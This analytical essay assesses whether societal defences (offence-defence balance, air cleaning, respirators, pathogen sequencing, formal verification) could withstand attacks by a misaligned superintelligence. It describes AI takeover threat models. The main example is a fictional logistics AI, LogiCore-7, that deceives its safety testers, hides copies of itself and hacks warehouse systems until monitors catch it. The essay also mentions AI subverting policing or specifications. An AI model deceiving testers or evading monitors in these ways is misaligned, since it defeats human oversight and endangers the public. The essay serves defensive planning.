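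Barten and Martin's theorem is true almost by definition, so the practical task is to find out which victories are sufficient. A pathogen that reaches everyone could kill most of a population by itself. Persuasion could be enough if it led ministers to hand over the country's security. Control of a city's water system might not be enough if staff can disconnect the computers and work the pumps by hand. The answer also depends on how success is defined.

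Many attacks that seem to belong to one domain also pass through others. To release a pathogen, an AI without a body must first obtain the materials and get someone or something to do the laboratory work, which gives defenders a chance to notice the hacking or bribery involved. Barten and Martin include a fictional story in which defenders catch an AI during such intermediate steps. A logistics AI called LogiCore-7 deceives its safety testers, hides copies of itself and breaks into warehouse control systems. Network monitors detect the odd traffic, a separate system detects its unusual use of computing power, and people isolate it in time. The monitors succeed because they do not rely on the AI's own logs and because the AI needs many steps. The story illustrates how several layers could together stop an attack, but because its outcome is invented, it is not evidence that they would.

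They also estimate who has the advantage now, though they call these estimates speculative. They think the attacker has a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in cyber conflict, while in physical defence it depends on the circumstances. If they are right, a society should give priority to biology, because its defences there are weak and an attacker's victory there could be enough by itself.

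### Which defences fail with their least protected member

A layer may itself depend on thousands of buildings, companies or cities, and their efforts can combine in different ways. A public good is something that benefits people whether or not they helped to provide it. Economists had usually assumed that its total supply was the sum of everyone's contributions, but the economist Jack Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) showed that it can also depend on the smallest contribution or the largest. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates this with a city's defences. The strength of a wall may depend on the builders' combined effort or on its lowest point. If there are several walls, only the highest may matter.

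| How efforts combine | Examples | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Cleaner air in a city's buildings | The average level of protection and how many people it reaches |
| Weakest link | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA, quarantine at an island's ports | The worst company or port |
| Best shot | Designing a vaccine, finding a software flaw and publishing the fix | Whether at least one team is good enough and shares its result |

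These are simplifications. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes, 2007) examines "weaker-link" and "better-shot" cases, which fall between the extremes. For example, one office without filters barely changes a city's average, but an infection can still spread to everyone who works there. A defence can also change type. One laboratory may design a vaccine for the world, but protection then depends on how many people receive it.

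Adding members makes some defences more reliable and others less. Suppose each company that makes DNA to order independently has a 99% chance of screening out dangerous requests properly. The chance that all of them do so is 61% with 50 companies and 13% with 200, and an attacker needs only one that does not. Varian also finds that, when members' costs differ, weakest-link systems become less reliable as the number of members grows, while total-effort systems become more reliable.

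People's incentives partly offset this. Hirshleifer found that the shortfall in voluntary effort is smallest under the weakest-link rule and largest under the best-shot rule. A person who neglects the lowest part of the wall endangers everyone, including themselves, whereas a country that wants a vaccine can wait for another country to develop it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this prediction with volunteers and found strong support for it. Hirshleifer thought the weakest-link incentive could explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

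But a poor city may be willing to help and still be unable to pay for its share. Varian shows that in a weakest-link system, the member with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level of protection for everyone. Such a system needs enforced minimum standards, and often subsidies for members who cannot meet them. Defenders can also redesign the system to limit the damage from one weak member. For example, if every computer in a hospital network can reach every other, one neglected laptop exposes them all. Dividing the network into sealed sections limits the loss to one section.

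### What happens as both sides invest more

AI will probably increase the effort available to both attackers and defenders. Whether that helps the defenders depends partly on the level of investment they start from. The offence-defence balance is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount spent by an attacker. It can change as both sides invest more, although writers often treat it as a fixed ratio. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) showed in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that in some conflicts, growing investment on both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

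Their model of software flaws is the easiest to follow. A system contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and fixes D, each searching at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so on average it has

A × (N − D) / N.

With 100 flaws, the results are as follows.

| Flaws found by each side | Flaws left for the attacker to use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
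| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender both search a little for flaws, they mostly find different ones, which benefits the attacker. Once both search thoroughly, the defender has already fixed nearly everything the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the early stage gap exploitation and the later one defensive saturation. They find the same pattern in land invasions, where an attacker can mass troops against a thin part of a long front unless the defender has enough troops to hold every part densely. Similarly, half a border wall gives much less than half the protection of a complete one, because the attacker can go around it.

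This gives some support to Buterin's hope that AI will let developers remove the flaws in critical software before release. But defenders could fall behind on the way there. If the attacker finds 90 flaws and the defender only 10, the attacker has 81 to use. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that, for organisations that lag behind, the favourable result holds only if they actually invest in defence. If developers write new code with another 100 flaws, and both sides still find 90, the number left for the attacker rises from 9 to about 50.

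Attackers may also damage the defence itself. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) compares how much an extra unit of AI effort achieves for each side. When both sides are already investing, its formula includes an "erosion premium" for attacks that make defensive AI less effective. This premium grows with the defender's investment, so attackers gain more from corrupting a defensive system the more the defender relies on it.

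Saturation requires a limited number of places to protect and a local advantage for the defender at each of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that missile defence probably does not meet these conditions, while defence against drone swarms may. For biological threats, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable AI for predicting proteins may not easily find cures for toxic agents that a weaker one designed. Defenders cannot prepare a separate cure for every possible pathogen, but they can filter the air in a finite number of buildings without having to identify the virus first.

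Asking whether AI favours attack or defence in general therefore tells us little. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that "offence-defence balance" can refer to cost, damage or difficulty, among other things, and that the aim is to shift the balance towards defence whichever side it favours now. For a particular layer, it is more useful to ask how much of the attack surface the defenders have covered. If a programme stops halfway, extra effort on both sides may still help the attacker.

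### Armouring the sheep or hunting the wolves

Buterin wants more defences that "armor the sheep" and fewer that "hunt down all the wolves". Filters, vaccines and secure software are the first kind because they protect people whoever the attacker is. The second kind, which includes surveillance and policing, works by finding and stopping dangerous people or machines.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis (2019) is the best-known case for hunting. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn no "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. But suppose anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Among billions of people, a few would do it. Bostrom argues that such a world would need extremely effective preventive policing and stronger global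 governance.

Buterin objects that people who discuss the hypothesis often assume that the only solution is a single dominant power watching everyone. He thinks this is unworkable in a world without such a power, and adds that a powerful AI could subvert top-down defences and turn them against the population. A central surveillance system could therefore become a common cause of failure, while an air filter can't be turned against the people it protects in this way.

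Kokotajlo replied that societies stop murder by catching murderers, not by armouring everyone. He is right that policing can be far cheaper than protecting every possible victim, and that armour alone leaves attackers free to keep looking for gaps. But policing murder can succeed even though some murders still happen, because a killer the police miss may kill only one person. If police stopped 99 in every 100 people with an engineered virus, the one they missed might still start a pandemic.

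Policing also depends on the police being stronger than the criminal and independent of it. Neither would be true of Consensus-1. Barten and Martin add that an AI police force could legally act only after an offender had broken a law, and only within its own country. It could not act against an AI that gained power by lawful persuasion or from abroad.

The two approaches work best together because they tend to fail for different reasons. Suppose small groups make 20 attempts at a biological attack over some decades. If policing stops 90% of them and passive protection independently stops 90% of the rest, each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 18%. With either approach alone, that chance is 88%. If an AI controls the police, only passive protection remains, and it helps only if the AI does not also control its electricity supply.

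## Check the biological defences: transmission, detection and coverage

A contagious pathogen keeps spreading after an attacker releases it, so a population's safety depends on how many people each case infects on average. Epidemiologists call this the reproduction number, written R0 when nobody takes countermeasures and R when people do. An outbreak grows while R is above 1 and dies out if R stays below 1. Common estimates of R0 are 2 to 3 for the first strain of COVID-19 and 12 to 18 for measles.

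Buterin's estimate of a ten- to twentyfold cut in transmission combines three measures. Cleaner air would cut transmission fourfold. Immediately telling people they are infected, so that they quarantine, would cut it threefold. Even a crude boost to the immune defences of the airways would cut it 1.5-fold. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold cut. Buterin thinks this would be enough to stop every existing airborne disease, including measles, and that much larger cuts are theoretically possible.

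Multiplying the effects of separate measures is valid only if each works as well on the transmission the others leave behind as it does alone. Suppose half of all transmission happens at home and half elsewhere, and that clean air in public buildings and keeping infected people at home each prevent 90% of transmission outside the home. Either measure alone cuts total transmission 1.8-fold, so multiplying would suggest a 3.3-fold cut for the two together. The true cut is 2.0-fold, because both measures act on the same half and neither reduces transmission within the household.

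### How filters and ultraviolet light clean the air

An infected person in a closed room breathes out particles that carry virus. The number of particles in the air levels off when they are removed as fast as the person breathes them out, so doubling the removal rate halves that level. Engineers express the removal rate in air changes per hour. If ventilation, settling and natural decay already remove the virus as fast as 2 air changes an hour would, cutting the level to a quarter requires a total of 8. In a 50-cubic-metre room, a filter would have to provide the other 6 by cleaning 300 cubic metres of air an hour.

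A HEPA filter, a dense mat of fine fibres, catches at least 99.97% of particles of 0.3 micrometres, which are among the hardest to trap. The practical limit is usually the fan, because one that moves enough air for a crowded room can be noisy and draughty, and people turn it down or off.

Germicidal ultraviolet (UV) light leaves particles in the air but makes the virus in them harmless by damaging its genetic material, as researchers behind an Australian trial explain in InSight+ (2026). Conventional lamps use a wavelength of about 254 nanometres, which can injure eyes and skin, so installers put the light inside a box with a fan or aim it across the top of the room, above people's heads. Far-ultraviolet light (far-UVC) has a shorter wavelength, usually 222 nanometres. It penetrates living tissue much less, so lamps can shine on people directly if their exposure stays within the safety limits.

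Far-UVC performs very well in experiments. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with airborne bacteria in which low levels of the light were equivalent to roughly 35 to 184 air changes an hour. Another experiment, in an occupied space, found the equivalent of 1,480. But the lamps can generate ozone, which irritates the lungs. According to *Efficacy of a far ultraviolet-C light technology for decontamination of surfaces* (2026), far-UVC also needs longer exposure times than conventional UV, and fitting many rooms with ceiling units might cost too much.

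If a lamp can match even 35 air changes an hour, a fourfold cut in airborne virus looks easy. But a fourfold cut in virus is not always a fourfold cut in infections. A standard model gives the chance of infection as

P = 1 − e^(−d)

where d is the dose a person inhales, in units chosen so that a dose of 1 infects 63% of people. Cutting a small dose from 0.4 to 0.1 reduces the chance from 33% to 9.5%, a 3.5-fold gain. Cutting a large dose from 4 to 1 reduces it only from 98% to 63%, or 1.6-fold. Clean air therefore helps least where exposure is heaviest, for instance when someone shares a bedroom with an infected person. It also does little for two people talking face to face, because the virus reaches the listener before it reaches the filter or enough of the light.

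### What happened when researchers tried it

Care homes are a natural place to test air cleaning, since residents spend nearly all their time indoors and catch many respiratory infections. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in four homes in South Australia. Each home had two matched zones. Staff ran UV appliances in one zone for six weeks while the other had none, and the zones swapped after a two-week break. The trial ran for seven of these cycles over 110 weeks.

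The researchers counted 248 infections in the periods without UV and 227 in the periods with it. The infection rate was 9% lower with the appliances on, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 23% lower to 9% higher, so the difference could easily have been chance. In a second analysis, which they added after the trial had run longer than planned, infections per week were 12.2% lower, a statistically significant difference. Facilities Dive quoted Michael Klompas, a medical researcher at Harvard, as saying the data so far "show a limited impact on preventing infections".

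A 9% reduction is a 1.1-fold cut, and even the most favourable end of the interval is only 1.3-fold, whereas Buterin assumes a fourfold cut. The comparison is not quite fair to him, because Shoubridge and colleagues put the appliances in corridors, lobbies and dining rooms but not in bedrooms. A fourfold cut in those areas would prevent 75% of the infections caught there, so it would produce an overall fall of 9% if residents caught only 12% of their infections there without UV. In that case, the equipment worked but reached too little of the transmission. The trial was also small and designed to detect a halving of infections, so it could easily miss a modest benefit.

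A larger trial in England makes this charitable reading harder to accept. The University of Bristol's *Portable air filters don't cut infection rates in care homes* (2026) describes how Alastair Hay and his team recruited 91 homes and 1,158 residents, and gave 47 of the homes HEPA filters for a winter. Each of those homes had up to five filters in communal areas and one in each bedroom for up to 16 residents. Staff mostly followed the instructions and kept the filters running. The filters made no difference to respiratory infections, hospital admissions, antibiotic prescriptions or staff sickness.

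Nobody measured the air in the British homes, so Hay's team could not tell whether the filters cleaned too little air or cleaned it well while residents went on infecting each other by touch. The filters may have been too weak because the researchers chose them partly to avoid noise and draughts. A planner would respond to weak filters with stronger equipment, but infection by touch would limit what any air-cleaning programme could do. A city that installs filters should therefore count them and also measure how quickly they remove particles from occupied rooms.

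The most encouraging figures come from the weakest study. Kristensen and colleagues compared ten Danish care homes without far-UVC lamps to one with lamps in its common rooms and one with lamps in both common rooms and bedrooms. Residents of the home with lamps only in common rooms had 88% fewer infections that needed hospital treatment. In the home that also had lamps in bedrooms, the reduction was only 31% and could have been due to chance. The homes were not assigned at random, and the one with the larger reduction also cleaned its common rooms every day, which most of the others did not. The company that makes the lamps is among the researchers' listed affiliations. The researchers say the pattern suggests bias or statistical uncertainty, and they call for a randomised trial.

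Such trials are under way. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* (Nix, Meeker and colleagues, 2024) sets out a Canadian trial comparing far-UVC lamps with placebo lamps, which the trial registry ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists as completed. The Victorian Department of Health says that ELUCIDAR, an Australian trial of upper-room lamps, was due to last a year from November 2024 and has been extended for a second. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* (Cornille, Luneau and colleagues, 2026) describes a third trial, in French nursing homes.

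All of these trials probably underestimate how well air cleaning would work in a protected society, because staff and visitors keep bringing in infections from a town where the air hasn't been cleaned. If the whole town had clean air, fewer of them would arrive infected. Nobody has run an experiment on that scale, so the fourfold figure remains a guess, supported by laboratory physics but not by the randomised care-home trials.

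### Immediate knowledge of infection

The threefold factor depends on how early people learn they are infected and what they do next. In Buterin's version, a device would test people passively, perhaps by sampling their breath or the air around them, and warn them within hours. The fraction of transmission this prevents is roughly the share of an infected person's transmission that would have happened after the warning, multiplied by the share of people who isolate and by how completely they isolate.

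Suppose the warning comes when 20% of the transmission has already happened, 80% of people isolate, and isolation prevents 90% of their remaining contacts. This prevents 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 58% of transmission, a 2.4-fold cut. A threefold cut requires preventing 67%. In Buterin's earlier story about a pandemic in 2042, about 60% of people stay home after a positive test, so the cut would be at most 2.5-fold even if their isolation were instant and perfect.

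Existing tests are still far from passive. CIDRAP's *Point-of-care respiratory virus testing in nursing homes could prevent hospital transfers* covers a randomised trial in 20 Toronto nursing homes, some of which received machines to run PCR tests on site. PCR, the polymerase chain reaction, copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect. The machines shorten the wait for a result, but staff still have to notice that somebody looks ill before they take a swab. Quicker results would therefore not help against a pathogen that causes no symptoms at first. Fewer hospital transfers would also not amount to a threefold fall in transmission.

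People who isolate lose wages, childcare and company, and they would soon stop cooperating with a test that often raises false alarms. If the device wrongly flags 1% of healthy people each day, a city of a million would have about 10,000 false alarms a day. A quick second test could clear most of the people flagged by mistake, so planners should count the stock of confirmatory tests, along with sick pay, as part of this defence.

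### Stimulating the immune system

Buterin's smallest factor has the least direct support. The body has general defences that respond to many kinds of microbe before it has made antibodies against a particular one. In principle, a nasal spray or a vaccine could prime these defences. The best-known attempt used BCG, the tuberculosis vaccine, which appears to strengthen responses to some other infections. But in the BRACE trial, which gave nearly 4,000 healthcare workers either BCG or a placebo, BCG did not lower the risk of COVID-19, according to results published in 2023.

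Other stimulants may do better, and Buterin expects much more from future technology. He imagines an automatic process that turns the discovery of a pathogen into instructions for tuning people's immune systems against it, and eventually a wearable device that prints and injects the right treatment. For today's society, a cautious estimate sets this factor at 1. The total then falls from 18 to 12, which matters little against a disease like influenza but a great deal against one like measles.

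### Respirators

Buterin's three factors leave out respirators, which may be the most dependable defence in an emergency. A respirator is a mask that seals against the face, so nearly all the air the wearer breathes passes through the filter. Under American workplace rules, a well-fitted disposable respirator, such as an N95, counts as reducing the contaminants the wearer inhales tenfold, and a reusable rubber one that covers the whole face counts as reducing them fiftyfold. Both types work without electricity or a network, and people can wear them on a bus, in a stairwell or in someone else's home.

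Respirators protect people less when they are worn for only part of the exposure. Suppose a respirator cuts the inhaled dose tenfold. Someone who wears it for 80% of their exposure, and takes it off to eat and sleep beside others, still inhales 20% + 8% = 28% of the original dose, a 3.6-fold reduction. Upgrading to a fiftyfold respirator improves this only to 4.6-fold, while wearing the tenfold one for 95% of the exposure improves it to 6.9-fold.

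Persuading people to wear any mask is a large part of the problem. In a trial in rural Bangladesh that Abaluck and colleagues published in 2022, promotion and free surgical or cloth masks raised the share of people wearing masks properly from 13% to 42%. Confirmed infections with symptoms fell by about 9%. These masks leak much more than respirators, so the trial is better evidence about adoption than about how well a tightly sealed mask protects.

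Respirators are most valuable for essential workers, such as those who supply food, water and power. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) considers a disease so lethal and contagious that these workers die or refuse to leave home. Those supplies would then fail, and people who never caught the disease would die as well. The paper recommends giving essential workers protective equipment good enough to make going to work safe.

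The quantities are manageable if the equipment is reusable. Suppose a country of 60 million has 5 million essential workers. At one disposable mask a day each, they would need about 900 million over six months, and the factories would be competing for workers during the pandemic. They would need only 5 million reusable respirators, plus spare filters, which the country could hand out in advance. Anyone checking this defence should ask whether workers already have a mask that fits them, because delivering masks from a distant warehouse would depend on having healthy drivers.

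### How much of the population the defences must reach

Coverage is the share of people, buildings or transmission that a defence reaches. Let a be the share of transmission that happens where the defences operate, and suppose they cut it there k-fold. The uncovered part, 1 − a, continues as before, so

R = R0 × [(1 − a) + a/k].

Spread stops when R is below 1. Rearranged, the condition is

a > (1 − 1/R0) / (1 − 1/k).

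| R0 of the pathogen | Coverage needed if k = 18 | If k = 12 | If k = 4 | If k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 55% | 67% | 100% only brings R to 1 |
| 3 | 71% | 73% | 89% | Impossible |
| 6 | 88% | 91% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 12 | 97% | 100% only brings R to 1 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 18 | 100% only brings R to 1 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

At an R0 of 18, the top of the usual range for measles, Buterin's full eighteenfold cut would still leave each case infecting one other person on average, even if the defences covered everyone. His claim about measles therefore has no margin at that R0. Existing immunity would help against measles, but nobody would be immune to a new pathogen. If the defences achieved only the 1.1-fold cut from the Australian trial, they could not stop anything with an R0 above 1.1.

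Coverage of transmission can be much lower than coverage of buildings. Imagine a city that equips 90% of its offices, schools, shops and stations but no homes. If 40% of transmission happens at home, the defences cover 90% of the remaining 60%, or 54% of all transmission. With k = 18, that coverage stops a pathogen only if its R0 is below about 2. Equipping the remaining public buildings would raise coverage to 60% at most, so the city would do better to start on bedrooms and kitchens, especially since infected people isolate at home.

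An average can hide an unprotected community. Suppose a country faces a pathogen with an R0 of 6, and its defences cover 90% of transmission. Its average R is below 1, which looks safe. But if the other 10% is mostly inside one poor region whose people mix largely with each other, R there is still close to 6, and the disease can infect nearly everyone in the region. A planner therefore has to apply the formula to each region and large social group separately.

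R below 1 also doesn't prevent the infections an attacker causes directly. Each person infected at the start leads on average to a chain of 1/(1 − R) cases, including the first. The chain has 10 cases at R = 0.9 and 2 at R = 0.5. If a few travellers bring in a natural disease, either value of R is low enough. If an AI infects a million people in a coordinated release, the total is 10 million cases at R = 0.9 and 2 million at R = 0.5. Defences against a deliberate attack therefore need to keep R further below 1 than defences against ordinary outbreaks do.

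Defences that fall short of the threshold are still much better than none. With an R0 of 6, k = 18 and 80% coverage, R is about 1.5. In a simple epidemic model, around 56% of people would eventually catch the disease, compared with more than 99% with no defences. Cases would also take nearly five times as long to double, leaving more time to make vaccines, hand out respirators and raise coverage.

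### Detecting an agent that causes no symptoms

Doctors usually discover a new disease when ill patients come to them. The weapon in *AI 2027* spreads quietly until the attacker triggers it, so people in every city could be infected before any hospital had unusual cases. Buterin thinks widespread sequencing makes this plan "very suspect".

A PCR test can find only the genetic sequences it was designed to detect. Untargeted sequencing reads the order of the chemical letters in fragments of genetic material from everything in a sample of sewage or air, and computers then sort the fragments. A fragment can raise the alarm if it resembles a dangerous family of viruses, carries marks of engineering, or has an unfamiliar sequence that becomes steadily more common each week in several places. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology,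 puts this steady growth at the centre of detection because anything that causes a pandemic has to grow exponentially.

The more a laboratory sequences, the earlier it can detect an outbreak. In late 2025, SecureBio Detection, a non-profit project, was reading about 60 billion pairs of fragments a week from 31 American sites, or nearly 2 billion per site. Suppose that when one person in 1,000 is infected, one fragment in 100 million comes from the pathogen. Each site's data would then contain almost 20 such fragments a week, enough for a computer to detect. With one person in 100,000 infected, there would be about one every five weeks, which would be hard to distinguish from noise. The true proportion varies enormously between pathogens, and some leave little trace in sewage, so air samples and volunteers' nasal swabs are useful additions.

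The next table shows how much time would remain after the alarm, assuming steady doubling until half the population is infected. Real epidemics slow down a little before that point.

| Share infected at the alarm | People infected in a city of 10 million | Time left if cases double every 3 days | Every 10 days | Every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 17 days | 56 days | 169 days |
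| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 27 days | 90 days | 269 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 37 days | 123 days | 369 days |

Collecting, sequencing and checking a sample might take two weeks, which must be subtracted from each figure. The first vaccine against COVID-19 took 326 days, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants to reduce this to 100 days for familiar types of virus. A vaccine could arrive in time against a slow-spreading agent, but the population would have to rely on equipment it already had if the agent spread fast.

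With a tenfold improvement in sensitivity, sequencing detects an agent 3.3 doublings earlier, which is 10 days for the fast agent and 100 days for the slow one. Sequencing is therefore best suited to a weapon that spreads quietly and that ordinary medicine would miss. Early detection also limits the deaths if an attacker learns of the alarm and triggers the weapon immediately. If only one person in 1,000 is infected by then, the trigger kills at most one in 1,000. In a city of 10 million, that is up to 10,000 deaths, a terrible loss but one the city would survive.

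Officials also have to trust an alarm enough to act on it. If 1,000 sites each have a 0.1% chance of a false alarm every week, officials will receive about one false alarm a week and may learn to ignore alarms. They need a quick way to confirm a signal and rules, set in advance, for how to respond, such as when to issue respirators or close airports. For a symptomless agent, those rules have to let officials act even when hospitals see nothing unusual.

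Esvelt's plan has three parts: delay, detection and defence. Governments and companies would delay an attack by making dangerous materials and knowledge harder to obtain, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. They would defend people with respirators and germicidal light, which work against pathogens that nobody has identified. Esvelt chose this combination because he expects tens of thousands of people to become able to start a pandemic, too many for deterrence or policing to stop them all. Delay matters less against a superintelligence, which would need no help with the knowledge, so protection would depend more on detection and defence.

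### Gaps in American defences

Most biological sensors in the United States are designed to detect known threats. BioWatch, a federal programme that began after the anthrax letters of 2001, draws city air through filters that technicians collect every day and test by PCR. Results take up to 36 hours. The Department of Homeland Security has reported more than 7 million tests and 149 detections, all of naturally occurring organisms. The national wastewater monitoring system, which began in 2020, also uses PCR to test for a short list of diseases, such as COVID-19, influenza and measles, so it would not detect an unfamiliar virus.

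*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, proposes ways to close such gaps. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, who led the work, was President Biden's White House homeland security adviser. The report recommends a nationwide monitoring system, with legal requirements for how much of the country it covers and how quickly it detects a threat. It also recommends much more untargeted sequencing and an early-warning fund that would release emergency money automatically.

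The recommendations for responding to an alarm also imply gaps in American defences. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call for a reserve of private laboratories and factories that the government could mobilise, modelled on the airliners that the American military can call up in a crisis. They want major hospitals to keep clinical trials permanently ready to start, and they want more capacity to produce protective equipment, tests and prototype vaccines quickly. They also want to turn a research programme for recognising engineered organisms into a standing service. In their summary, they emphasise monitoring, medicine and manufacturing, but do not give comparable emphasis to a programme for cleaning the air in buildings, from which Buterin expects the largest single reduction.

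The title refers to the idea, close to Buterin's, that good defences would discourage attackers. The Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (CGSR, 2026) likewise reported from a workshop that biological attacks call for a different kind of deterrence than usual. It added that many experts consider the United States more vulnerable to biological threats than ever.

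### The Munich exercise

In February 2025 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organisation, ran a tabletop exercise at the Munich Security Conference with 14 participants from government, industry and research. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes the scenario and the participants' discussion. In the scenario, an apocalyptic group called KILL-9 poses as a biotechnology start-up, uses AI tools to engineer a virus and releases it in the fictional country of Ankovia. Its members expect to survive on a well-stocked rural compound.

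| Date in the scenario | Cases | Deaths | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2026 | 54,712 | 821 | Doctors have found the outbreak, which has reached 13 countries |
| 12 August 2026 | 363,333 | 9,715 | The World Health Organization has declared a pandemic emergency |
| 14 August 2027 | 856,763,136 | 60,206,021 | Distribution of a vaccine begins |

In the scenario, cases rise 6.6-fold in the first four weeks, doubling about every ten days. If sewage sequencing had caught the virus at 5,000 cases, responders would have gained roughly five weeks. That is a small part of the 13 months they waited for a vaccine, even with AI speeding up its development. The five weeks would matter most to a society that could use them at once, with respirators already in people's homes and filters ready to run at full power. Nearly all of the deaths (more than 90%) occur after the emergency declaration.

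The numbers come from an epidemiological model that a consulting firm built for the exercise, so they are illustrative rather than predictive. The participants found the scenario plausible and concluded that existing security measures and outbreak controls could not manage such a risk. None favoured waiting to see how it developed. They disagreed about how much AI would help an attacker, because some thought getting materials and learning laboratory skills would remain serious obstacles.

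Participants in Munich mostly discussed prevention, and their favourite idea was to restrict the most powerful biological design tools to users with a legitimate purpose. This could work against KILL-9 but not against a misaligned AI with laboratories provided by a government. One participant suggested that AI may help small groups more with attack and states more with defence, since states can already make biological weapons but could gain much better surveillance and faster vaccines. Severance and colleagues also recommend using AI for preparedness.

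KILL-9 places no value on the existing order, so resilience would probably not deter it. Against such a group, defences protect a population only by limiting the harm an attack does.

### Agents outside the estimate

Buterin concedes that his biological arguments do not cover mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and recommended against creating them. These bacteria could persist in soil and water and infect people from there. The formula for coverage would then be of little use, because it counts only infections passed from person to person.

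Buterin answers that mirror life could not produce a sudden, clean victory, and that it is easier to see how both sides could defend themselves against it. He says the same of mosquito-sized killer drones. This is a fair reply to *AI 2027*, which ends with most people dead within hours. It is less reassuring about survival, because an organism that ruined harvests over ten years could kill as many people as one that filled hospitals in a week.

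An attacker who knows that a city has cleaned its air can also choose an agent that spreads by touch or through food, water or animals. Suppose only 70% of a pathogen's transmission is airborne. Even perfect installation then gives only 70% coverage, and with k = 18 the defences stop the pathogen only if its R0 is below about 3. Handwashing, clean water and pest control defend against the other routes, so a planner should inspect them too. Early testing also has an advantage here, because isolating infected people works against most routes.

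Defences that would probably stop any one agent could still fail against several released at once. Esvelt warned in 2022 that many viruses released together across travel hubs could threaten the stability of civilisation. If each of a dozen agents independently had a 20% chance of getting past a society's defences, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 93%. Buterin expects sequencing to catch even combinations of pathogens and chemicals that are harmless separately, but sequencing reads only genetic material, so it could find the pathogens but not the chemicals.

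The number of pathogens matters much more for some defences than for others. Twelve pathogens may require twelve vaccines, with separate tests and separate decisions for each about which patients to treat first. Respirators, filters and germicidal lamps work on all airborne pathogens at once, although a single pathogen that gets past them may be enough for an attack to succeed. Societies that expect a deliberate attack therefore have good reason to install this general protection first, then use vaccines to end an emergency that the equipment has slowed.

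## Check whether power, water and communications can be disabled all at once

A power cut can undo much of the protection against a pathogen. Suppose clean air is holding an epidemic in check, but the power fails for ten days and cases start doubling every three days. By the time power returns, there are ten times as many cases.

Buterin's second precondition is resistance to hacking. Defenders can make the software too hard to break, or they can make sure people survive while it is broken. Buterin argues mainly for the first approach.

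### Why Buterin expects defenders to win eventually

Many security professionals think the best anyone can do is patch flaws quickly and stockpile a few others to deter attackers. Buterin is more hopeful. If only attackers have a superintelligent bug-finder, they will find many flaws. But once equally good tools are openly available, developers can run them on every change to their code, and he thinks this "endgame" strongly favours defenders.

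To support this, he extrapolates a trend in the number of bugs per thousand lines of code written with the best techniques. The trend comes from a survey by an AI research tool, so it is weak evidence. Larger programs also tend to have more flaws. At one flaw per 10,000 lines, a program of 10 million lines has about 1,000. He therefore also stresses isolation. Developers can confine each component so that a flaw in it cannot spread, and leave only a small core of code that everything else has to trust.

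Developers can then formally verify the core, which means writing an exact specification of what the program must do and proving mathematically that the program meets it. A test of a dam's controller might try a million combinations of water level and gate position, but a proof that the controller never opens two particular gates together covers every combination. The main obstacle has been labour. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system core with fewer than 10,000 lines of code, took roughly 20 person-years.

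AI could do most of this work without anyone having to trust it, because a small, simple program can check each step of a proof. A misaligned AI could refuse to write a proof, but it would find it very hard to get a false one accepted. It could do more harm by helping to write a specification that leaves something out.

According to Inabinet, in *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer*, Buterin said in May 2026 that he expects AI-assisted verification to become one of the most important tools in security, but not a complete solution. A proof can rest on a wrong assumption or miss a flaw in the hardware or in a neighbouring system. Meltdown and Spectre, processor flaws disclosed in 2018, let programs read memory that should have been closed to them, and a proof that assumed a perfect processor would not have ruled this out. In the talk *Formal Verification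 is Overrated*, a maintainer of the software-testing tool Hypothesis goes further and argues that none of three common reasons for promoting formal verification is sufficient.

Buterin makes two exceptions to his optimism. Some flaws will remain because human intentions are complicated and hard to describe. Others will remain in components that do not matter for security, because companies will use better tools to write more code or save money. He thinks neither exception applies to whether an attacker can take full control of "the thing keeping us alive".

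A power grid can collapse without anyone breaking into it if its operating rules have a gap, and an ordinary email service becomes critical when the crews who repair power or water systems depend on it.

He admits that he is more optimistic than most experts, but adds that if a hundred million superintelligent copies could not produce secure critical code, superintelligence must be much weaker than *AI 2027* assumes. This is a good argument that such code is possible, but it doesn't show that the copies would write it for the defenders or that anyone would install it in time.

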